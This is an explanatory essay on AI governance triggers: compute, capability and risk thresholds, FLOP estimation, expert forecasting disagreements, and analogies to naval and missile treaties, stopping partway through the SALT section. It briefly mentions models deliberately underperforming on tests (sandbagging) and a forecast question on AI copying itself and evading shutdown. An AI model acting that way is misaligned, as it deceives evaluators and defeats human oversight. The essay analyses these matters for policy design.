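# Tying AI Obligations to Compute and Capability Measures Instead of Risk Estimates

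## What does it mean to tie AI duties to a measurable trigger?

A measurable trigger is a condition, usually a number or a test result, at which a duty on the developer of an AI system begins. Lawmakers and companies use such triggers because there is no agreed way to measure the danger that advanced AI will cause harm on a very large scale. Instead, they measure a proxy, something that stands in for the danger. In law, the usual proxy has been training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Company safety policies rely more on tests of what a model can do, and some rules are based on how many people use a model or how much its developer earns. The duties range from filing a report to halting development.

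Suppose two governments want developers to add safeguards before going further with a model. They could write the trigger in at least three ways:

- if the chance of a catastrophe exceeds 1%;
- if training used more than 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit in which developers count training compute);
- if the model passes a named test, say of breaking into computer networks.

The 1% version is the hardest to apply, though it looks the most direct. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists the terms such a rule must specify: which scenarios count, over what period and territory, how directly the model must have caused the harm, and whether the figure means total risk or only what the model adds to existing risk. Regulators in other industries do specify such terms. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe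 flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. Tolerance still varies widely. In one survey cited in the paper, the acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year.

AI also lacks the accident records that make such figures usable. Estimates of its risks come mostly from modelling and expert judgement, and experts disagree widely. A company that puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and a government that puts it at 10% can therefore agree to the same wording, but when the model is ready, the government will think the duty has begun and the company, in equally good faith, will not.

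If the trigger is compute, the parties have to agree on a count and on which operations it includes. If the trigger is a test, they have to agree on the test, the pass mark, who runs it, and how hard the testers try to get the model's best performance. The parties may argue bitterly over these points, but records or a repeat of the test can help settle the arguments without anyone having to change their mind about how dangerous AI is. Before starting a training run, a developer also knows roughly how much compute it will take, whereas a test needs a model to run on. A duty that has to apply before training starts, such as securing the computers against theft, can therefore be tied to planned compute but hardly to a test score.

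### How a model is made and how to count its compute

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that developers adjust during training. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and trains it to predict the next one. Pretraining loss measures the model's prediction error, so lower is better. In post-training, the developer trains the model further to follow instructions and use tools, for instance on examples of a particular task or by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Running the trained model is called inference. Producing one answer takes far less compute than training, but according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, the total inference compute for a widely used model can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

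A FLOP is a single operation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI training, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at full speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 of these chips a year. The first model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimated to be above that level was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, and Epoch AI's *Model counts* projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

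For a standard language model, anyone who knows its size and the amount of training text can estimate the figure on the back of an envelope. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. That makes two operations per parameter for the forward pass, in which the model produces its prediction. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about twice as many, another four. Hence

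C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, works through the case of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens: 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of 10^26. To reach 10^26, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens.

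The formula assumes a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models are instead mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, counts only the active parameters. The other method, based on hardware, multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached, which is typically 30–50% in large training runs. In the Commission's example, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours to train on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

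Developers can estimate a model's training compute quite precisely, and the European Commission asks them for a figure accurate to within 30%. Outside estimates are much less precise. Epoch AI treats its own as accurate to within a factor of three either way when the developer has published the relevant details, and to within a factor of about 31 when it has to guess at training time and hardware, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-4. The two best-known legal thresholds, 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California, differ by a factor of only 10, so an outside estimate may not show which side of a threshold a secretive developer's model falls on.

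The parties also have to decide what to count. For the most capable models, the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including post-training. If a developer has another model write 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, provided the data are not public. Developers may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which the new one learns. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining. They noted that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of, and that developers fine-tune so often that constantly re-measuring compute would be a nuisance. The argument was reasonable on 2024 figures, but it weakens as developers use more compute for post-training. Two parties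 that had both accepted "10^26" but counted differently could then reach different totals for the same model.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a numerical score, such as multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects. In others, known as red-teaming, experts probe a model by hand for specific dangerous skills or for ways around its safeguards. Tests can be fairly realistic. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites as evidence a test that runs AI agents on a simulated company network and records how far they get through a 32-step attack.

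Companies rarely write their triggers as test scores, though. One of Anthropic's, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction, so somebody still has to judge which test results amount to "significant" help. The review found something like a number in only one of the company's thresholds, the one for automating AI research, and found no explanation of how the company would measure it.

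Koessler and colleagues sort triggers by what they measure. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which extra safety measures become necessary. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a rule that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. More compute tends to lower loss, lower loss tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk. Each of these relationships is loose, and compute is the least direct indicator of risk.

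From this they give each kind of threshold a different role. Compute thresholds should act as a first filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny and perhaps some precautionary security. Capability thresholds should be the main trigger for further safety measures, up to a pause. Risk thresholds would be the ideal basis for such decisions, since they concern the harm itself and allow cyberattacks and bioweapons to be compared on one scale. But risk estimates are too unreliable, and a company that wants to proceed has an incentive to produce a low one. Heim and Koessler add that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and more provisional the duty it triggers should be, a principle that is useful well beyond compute. US environmental regulators do something similar with contaminated sites, where a concentration above a set level leads to a full risk assessment, which guides what happens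 next.

This scheme still uses risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues want regulators or companies to choose an acceptable level of risk, model how a capability could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold where the estimated risk would pass that level. They would use the estimate once, in advance, to set the threshold, and would not need it to judge whether a particular model has crossed it. This clearly helps a single company or regulator, because it is harder to decide after the fact that a risk is acceptable. It helps less when the people setting the threshold disagree about the estimate.

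Real policies mix these kinds of threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks, in the version Anterola and colleagues examined, depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale", so it is close to a risk threshold. OpenAI's "High" level depends on whether a model can automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. The same model could meet OpenAI's condition without meeting Google DeepMind's.

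Other triggers measure how widely a model is used or how large its developer is. The EU's criteria include 10,000 registered business users, and California reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The number of users is relevant to accidents, since a fault in a popular product reaches more people, but it has little to do with the danger from a model stolen before release. Company size is even less closely related to the danger. California's expert group cautioned that thresholds such as employee headcount "may inadvertently ignore key players", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

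### Four ways a trigger can fail

A measure can fail as a trigger if other parties cannot observe it, if it tracks danger badly, if developers can manipulate it, or if it loses its meaning over time, so that a threshold that is right one year is wrong the next. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) similarly advised California, in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, that a definition of covered models should be "risk-tracking, resilient to circumvention, clear, and flexible". A measure that does well on one of these properties often does badly on another. The rankings below are Heim and Koessler's first-pass judgements from 2024, not measurements.

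| Measure | Can outsiders verify it? | Correlation with risk | Difficulty of circumvention | How often it needs updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Loss | Medium | Medium to high | High | Medium |
| Capability evaluations | Medium | Medium to high | Low to medium | Medium |
| Number of users | Medium | High for some risks, low for others | High | High |
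| Risk estimates | Medium | High | Medium | Low |

The "medium" rating for verifying risk estimates seems generous, because an outsider can check the arithmetic in an estimate and still reject the judgements behind it. The "high" rating for compute reflects what could be verified more than what is verified now. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and could confirm a customer's total without seeing the model. Yet *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all three jurisdictions it studied relied on the developer's own figure and had no independent technical means of checking it. Capability tests are even harder to check, because many of them are company secrets.

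*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) says that regulators can measure training compute reliably, though it may be a poor proxy for risk, while data on how people use a model after release may reflect risk well but be hard to get. Capability falls somewhere between the two. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that capability thresholds often leave out conditions outside the model. The same skill at finding software flaws is less dangerous where few people want to misuse it or where defenders patch quickly.

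Compute's clearest advantage is that it is harder to manipulate than a test score. With a given training method, a developer who uses less compute to stay under a threshold gets a weaker model. But a test score can fall without the model becoming less capable, because the developer can choose a test that gives a low score or the model can underperform on purpose (sandbagging).

This advantage shrinks over time. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same 10^26 FLOP, and a trained model can also perform better by using more compute on each answer, which a count of training operations doesn't include. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing compute rules and found none that attached a duty to inference. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) thinks any fixed number will inevitably become obsolete and hopes quick, regular updates can compensate. Another option is to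 define the threshold relative to other systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. That definition updates automatically as the technology improves, but it measures how a system compares with others rather than how dangerous it is, so a system could drop out of scope because its rivals improved, even if it could still do as much harm as before.

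## Can parties who disagree about catastrophe agree on a trigger?

People who have thought hard about AI commonly give estimates of the chance of catastrophe as far apart as 0.1% and 10%. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% for a slightly reworded question put to the audience of an event at Harvard. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates by well-known figures, from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It also notes that other people put the risk at practically zero.

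Some of the spread arises because people are answering different questions. Many give no time frame, and some mean extinction while others mean a permanent loss of power. Surveys also attract worried people, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns about its own panel of 272 experts. But the gap remains large when everyone answers the same carefully worded question, and two serious attempts to resolve it through argument did not close it.

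### Two attempts to close the gap by argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons or other dangers. The rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about events less than two years away. Participants estimated the chance of various disasters, read one another's reasoning and could earn bonuses for persuasive arguments.

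Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few people changed their minds, even among the most active.

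Neither set of estimates is a neutral measure of the danger. Readers discussing the announcement noted that about 42% of the experts, against 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. They also noted that in a companion survey of the general public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. A member of the Institute's staff thought that experts and practised forecasters were less susceptible to this effect, but nobody had tested this. A rule that applies "when the risk exceeds 1%" would have the same problem, because a person's estimate might be above or below 1% depending on how the question was asked.

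Critics of the tournament suspected that the two camps had barely engaged with each other. The Institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried participants, most of them recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, or by the wider effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, debated on a forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

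The researchers asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited government and public reactions to AI in the months after GPT-4's release.

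The study included only 22 hand-picked people, so it cannot show how common either view is. It is better evidence about why the views persist. Each side could state the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause. Stubbornness is also not unique to disagreements about AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had worked with an intellectual opponent reported a clear change of belief.

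This persistent disagreement looks odd given Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they start from the same prior probabilities and their conclusions are common knowledge between them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and it plainly failed in this study. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. Further discussion does little to resolve a difference of that kind.

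### Which observations would change minds?

Evidence might persuade people whom argument does not. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible events that could shift opinion, nearly all by 2030, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would consider the long-run risk to be if it happened. The table shows the median answers to five of the questions, as reported by Rosenberg and colleagues. "Risk" here means the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, which the groups had initially put at 0.10% and 25%.

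| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator concludes that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The compute needed for a leading result in a major AI field falls 100-fold within a month | 2% | 0.3% | 15% | 32% |
| Most careful thinkers accept a theoretical solution to alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
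| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| The US government requires testing before release | 10% | 0.1% | 80% | 21% |

The question that did most to narrow the gap between the groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would cut a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Most of that reduction comes from the case where the evaluators don't find this ability and the worried group lowers its estimates slightly. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but only to 1%.

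Other events would matter a great deal to only one side. A theoretical solution to alignment would lower the worried group's estimate from 25% to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged. AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics, which neither group expected to change its view much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* notes that if a single question could settle so large a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

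Track records don't settle the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall on the 38 shorter-term questions resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on three benchmarks, experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that models reached, while superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. The experts were therefore closer on the speed of progress, but this is much weaker evidence about whether progress will end in disaster.

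Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel how likely an AI-related catastrophe was under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress was slow, and at 5% and 10% if it was rapid. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that, in their written reasons, optimists and pessimists alike thought faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach that scale or whether smaller ones would prompt governments to act first.

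Experts and superforecasters disagree less about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. People who cannot agree on a trigger meant to prevent extinction may therefore agree on one meant to prevent a major power grid failure.

Disagreements about capability also tend to end, because the capability either appears or doesn't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them gave an 81% chance, while another quarter gave only 30%. Mathematicians can check a proof, so the outcome can show which group was closer, but no comparable test will settle a disagreement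 about extinction in time to act on the answer.

### Agreeing on a condition without agreeing on the reason

People often agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) called such settlements *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. For example, some people want to protect an endangered species because they think nature is valuable in itself, and others because the species might one day yield a medicine, but they can vote for the same law. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They argued that researchers who studied present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who studied the long-term dangers of much more capable systems could back some of the same policies while still disagreeing about what mattered most.

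Two governments may agree on a trigger for different reasons. One may fear that AI will escape human control and the other that criminals will use it to break into banks, but both may want a report on every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

Sunstein also described the opposite kind of agreement, in which people accept a general principle but leave its application open. Such agreements are easier to reach but bind less. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Koessler and colleagues note that the text allowed the companies to define those thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the setting in which people use a model or other factors. The companies had agreed to set thresholds, but not on what to measure or what level to choose.

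Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies what people can write into enforceable agreements, helps explain why the choice of measure matters. A fact is observable if the parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to an outsider such as a court. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Oliver Hart and John Moore, 1988) analyses a buyer and a seller who both learn what a good is worth and what it costs to make, but cannot prove either to a judge. Their contract therefore cannot depend on those facts.

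A risk estimate is harder to verify than a dangerous capability or the amount of compute used in training. Each party can see only the estimate another party announces, not what it really believes, and no court could establish that the risk from a model was 1.2% rather than 0.8%. Engineers inside a company may observe a dangerous capability but be unable to convince a rival government that it exists, unless outsiders can run the tests themselves. Training compute leaves records that a third party could inspect.

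In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks what condition should allow signatories to relax a cap on training compute. Finke observes that the more accurately a condition tracks danger, the harder it generally is to tell unambiguously whether it has been met. One option is a council of experts that would forecast the likelihood of human extinction over, say, 25 years. Finke expects governments to resist this, because they may rank the dangers differently from the council or be more or less cautious, and would see its verdict as a loss of sovereignty. Finke still ranks accuracy above verifiability, but assumes that the signatories already fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s; verifiability matters more if they don't.

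In legal terms, a compute threshold is a rule and a ban on "unacceptable risk" is a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) treats the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers who set a limit of 55 miles per hour decide what is too fast before anyone drives, whereas a ban on excessive speed leaves a court to decide afterwards. A rule takes more work to write and a standard takes more work to apply, so rules are worth writing when similar cases keep coming up. That reasoning seems to favor a standard for AI, since few models pass 10^26 FLOP and they differ a good deal from one another. The stronger argument for a rule is that two governments that disagree a hundredfold about the danger have no judge whose reading of "unacceptable" both would accept, whereas Kaplow's drivers all answer to the same courts.

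Holden Karnofsky (2024), whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe is listed as 50% in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, gave the approach its best-known form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. A developer commits in advance that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, it will have certain protections in place or delay the model. For instance, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure that users could not easily get such help from it. Someone who thinks such a model is decades away gives up very little by agreeing today.

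Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a much heavier duty, a "pause button" that would stop training runs above a set amount of compute. They argue that AI is too new and opaque for anyone to calculate its risk the way aviation regulators do, and that tests for dangerous capabilities miss failures nobody thought to test for. A limit on compute requires neither a risk estimate nor a capability test, and it can take effect before a dangerous model exists.

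The difficulty of estimating risk is a reasonable argument for choosing compute as the measure, but it doesn't help much with choosing the threshold. If the risk can't be estimated, nobody can show that it becomes intolerable at 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^27. A government that doubts the danger will also want a stronger reason than uncertainty before it gives up a valuable technology.

### A worked example

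An example with invented numbers shows which disagreements a trigger can avoid. Suppose an AI capability might cause a loss of 1,000 if it arrives. A duty to add safeguards costs 10 and halves the chance of that loss. The parties can adopt the duty now and pay the 10 whatever happens, or agree that it begins only if the capability appears.

Three parties consider the offer. The worried party thinks the capability will probably arrive and may well cause harm. The forecast sceptic agrees about the harm but doubts the capability will arrive. The harm sceptic expects the capability to arrive but doubts it will cause harm.

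| | Chance that the capability arrives | Chance of harm if it does | Value of the duty once it begins | Accepts the duty now? | Accepts it with a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried party | 80% | 10% | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Forecast sceptic | 5% | 10% | 50 | No | Yes |
| Harm sceptic | 80% | 0.2% | 1 | No | No |

For the worried party, the duty halves a 10% chance of losing 1,000, so it is worth 50 once the capability has arrived. This party puts the chance of arrival at 80%, which makes the duty worth 40 today, well above its cost of 10. The forecast sceptic puts that chance at 5%, which makes the duty worth 2.5, too little to justify paying 10 now. With a trigger, the forecast sceptic signs, because it pays only if the capability arrives, when the duty is worth 50. The harm sceptic refuses with or without a trigger, because it would be paying 10 for something worth 1.

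In symbols, let *p* be the chance that the capability arrives, *h* the chance of harm if it does, *L* the loss, *r* the share of the risk that the duty removes and *c* its cost. A party gains from a triggered duty if

p × (r × h × L − c) > 0, which means h > c / (r × L).

As long as *p* is above zero, it cancels out. Parties can therefore agree on a trigger even if they disagree about whether a capability is coming, provided that each thinks the chance of harm would be above 10 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 2%, if it came.

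So it matters which kind of sceptic is more common. The sceptics in the 2023 study look mostly like harm sceptics. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, close to the worried group's 88%. The groups differed over what would follow. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress.

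Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a more extreme level of capability, at which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future and has an advantage over them like the one humans had over other animals in 2023. The worried group's median estimate for when this would happen was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups were closer on the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, a wider category that includes mass deaths and widespread misery. The worried group put it at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Many of the sceptics seem to doubt that AI this powerful will arrive soon, rather than that it would be dangerous, so they could agree to a duty triggered by its arrival. But a duty that begins only then may begin too late to be useful.

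Whether the harm sceptic refuses also depends on the size of the possible loss. If it is 100,000 instead of 1,000, the duty is worth 100 to the harm sceptic, who would then sign while still estimating the risk at 0.2%. Some of the study's sceptics reasoned this way, and one thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance. When the possible loss is 1,000, the worried party gains 40 from a triggered duty and the harm sceptic loses a net 9, so the worried party could pay the sceptic to agree. The two could also bet on the outcome.

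### Where the line falls

Most real triggers are points on a scale. Suppose both parties think harm becomes more likely as training compute grows, consistent with the 2026 panel's view that faster progress is riskier. The worried party puts the chance of harm at 2% for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, 10% at 10^27 and 30% at 10^28. The harm sceptic's figures are 0.02%, 0.2% and 2%.

The safeguards are worth their cost once the chance of harm passes 2%, so the worried party wants the compute threshold at 10^26 and the harm sceptic wants it at 10^28. If both must consent, the threshold will be 10^28. The worried party will still sign, since the duty is worth 150 to it at that level, but developers will have increased training compute a hundredfold without safeguards by then. Among many parties, the least worried one whose consent is necessary sets the threshold.

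A lighter duty can start at a lower compute threshold. Suppose that reporting a model to a regulator costs 0.1 and cuts the risk by a tenth. At 10^27 FLOP, the harm sceptic sees a 0.2% chance of a loss of 1,000, so cutting that risk by a tenth is worth 0.2 and the sceptic accepts the duty. Reporting breaks even at only a 0.1% chance of harm, so the parties could agree to require reports above a low threshold and safeguards above a higher one. The assumed one-tenth reduction is doubtful, though, because a report makes nobody safer unless somebody reads it and has the power to act.

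Reports could also provide the evidence that sceptics ask for, such as proof that a model can evade shutdown. But even that finding would have raised the median sceptic's risk estimate in the study to only 1%. If the example's break-even points applied, that estimate would be more than high enough to justify reporting, but only half as high as it would need to be to justify the safeguards.

A party may also agree to a trigger that it won't want to honour once a model reaches it. Suppose a party puts the chance of the capability arriving at 5% and the chance of the harm at 0.2%. Its expected net loss from signing is 5% of 9, or 0.45, which a little good publicity could offset. If the capability then arrives, complying means a loss of 10 for a benefit the party values at 1, so it will look for a way out. Until then, nobody can distinguish this party from the forecast sceptic, who would comply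 willingly. Agreement on a distant trigger is therefore weak evidence of agreement about what to do when a model reaches it.

### Does the argument simply move to the number?

Parties who disagree only about what is coming can agree on a trigger, because the forecast sceptic and the worried party want the same line. If they disagree about harm, however, a measurable line largely just moves their argument from risk to whether the line belongs at 10^26 or 10^28, as governments and companies argue over real thresholds. Each side's preferred line follows from its estimate of the danger, and making the line measurable doesn't bring the estimates closer.

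Even when parties disagree about harm, the dispute is easier to manage if they argue over a compute threshold. They can settle the number before anyone has a finished model to sell and then apply it to every later model, whereas a risk threshold invites the same dispute each time. They can also bargain over the number. The worried party and the sceptic might agree on 10^27 operations in return for a concession on another issue, but neither could sincerely adopt a probability of harm halfway between their estimates.

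The parties can also make some later changes to the compute threshold without reopening the question of danger. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold when a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous best model needed. The threshold would then stay at roughly the same level of capability as algorithms improve. The parties would have to agree on the tests, but they wouldn't have to agree again on how dangerous that level is.

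Parties could also postpone the hardest part, which is agreeing on the conditions for safe development. Finke recommends that a cap on training compute last for a fixed period while a new organisation works out those conditions, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Evidence could accumulate in the meantime, but the forecasting studies give reason not to expect too much from it. The most helpful question that 22 people could find in eight weeks was expected to remove only about a twentieth of a typical pair's disagreement.

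The dispute about risk can also return when the parties decide what the duty requires. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and anyone with the records can check whether a model exceeds that threshold. But as Koessler and colleagues point out, the measures the developer must then take have to be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. A company and a regulator may agree that the duty has begun and then disagree by a factor of 100 about how much it demands. A duty to file a named report or to keep a model's parameters on secured computers leaves less room for such disagreement than a duty to make the model adequately safe.

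## How have measurable stand-ins worked in arms control and banking?

Governments limited measurable proxies for danger long before AI. In 1922 the main naval powers capped the tonnage of their warships. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union capped missile launchers and the size of underground nuclear tests. Since 1988 banking regulators have used formulas, some cruder than others, to set the minimum capital a bank must hold. Countries and banks largely kept to these limits, with some cheating. They also put their effort into whatever the limits left out, and they argued for years over how to measure compliance.

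### Warship tonnage

The Washington Naval Treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships, essentially its battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and the British Empire could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns of more than 16 inches. Tonnage is a simpler measure than a fleet's strength, which depends on its guns, armour, speed, crews and bases. No formula combines these into one figure that rival admirals would accept.

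A ship's weight changes with its load, so the negotiators invented "standard displacement", the weight of the ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition and food, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, calls this a useful compromise, although no ship was ever in that condition. Leaving out fuel helped countries like the United States, whose ships had to carry a lot of it to cross oceans. The treaty also defined a ton as 2,240 pounds. But ships already completed kept the ratings their navies had given them, so the totals mixed several methods of weighing from the start.

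The limits required large sacrifices from the parties. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), the United States opened the conference by offering to give up 30 ships, built or under construction, totalling 846,000 tons, and the final treaty committed it to give up 771,000 tons.

The treaty allowed smaller warships to weigh up to 10,000 tons each and carry 8-inch guns, but it didn't limit how many a country could build. Navies built cruisers right up to the weight and gun limits, and these ships became known as treaty cruisers. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan accepted overall limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines too. The text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, used standard displacement for all surface warships and a separate definition for submarines.

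Some countries also understated their ships' weight. Naval Gazing calls the cheating extensive and names Japan's Mogami-class cruisers as probably the worst case. The 1922 treaty made this easy, because each government reported the displacement of its own new ships and nobody had a right to inspect them. The treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider changes in response to new technology, but it had no remedy for a party that no longer wanted limits. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

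### Missile launchers

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an interim agreement in 1972 that limited launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that fire long-range missiles. *1972 SALT I* (1972) barred both sides from starting to build more fixed silos for intercontinental missiles and from converting silos for light missiles to hold heavy ones. Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes the agreement as a "holding action" to limit competition while talks continued.

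Launchers were an attractive stand-in because each side could count the other's from a distance. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain that silos are large, fixed and easy to tell apart from civilian buildings. A satellite could photograph a silo but could not show how many warheads its missile carried.

The United States and the Soviet Union were both developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and aim them at different targets. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that the agreement covered neither warheads nor bombers, so both sides could expand their forces by adding either. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), written from the American side, estimated that MIRVs would take the Minuteman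 force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100 without any new launchers.

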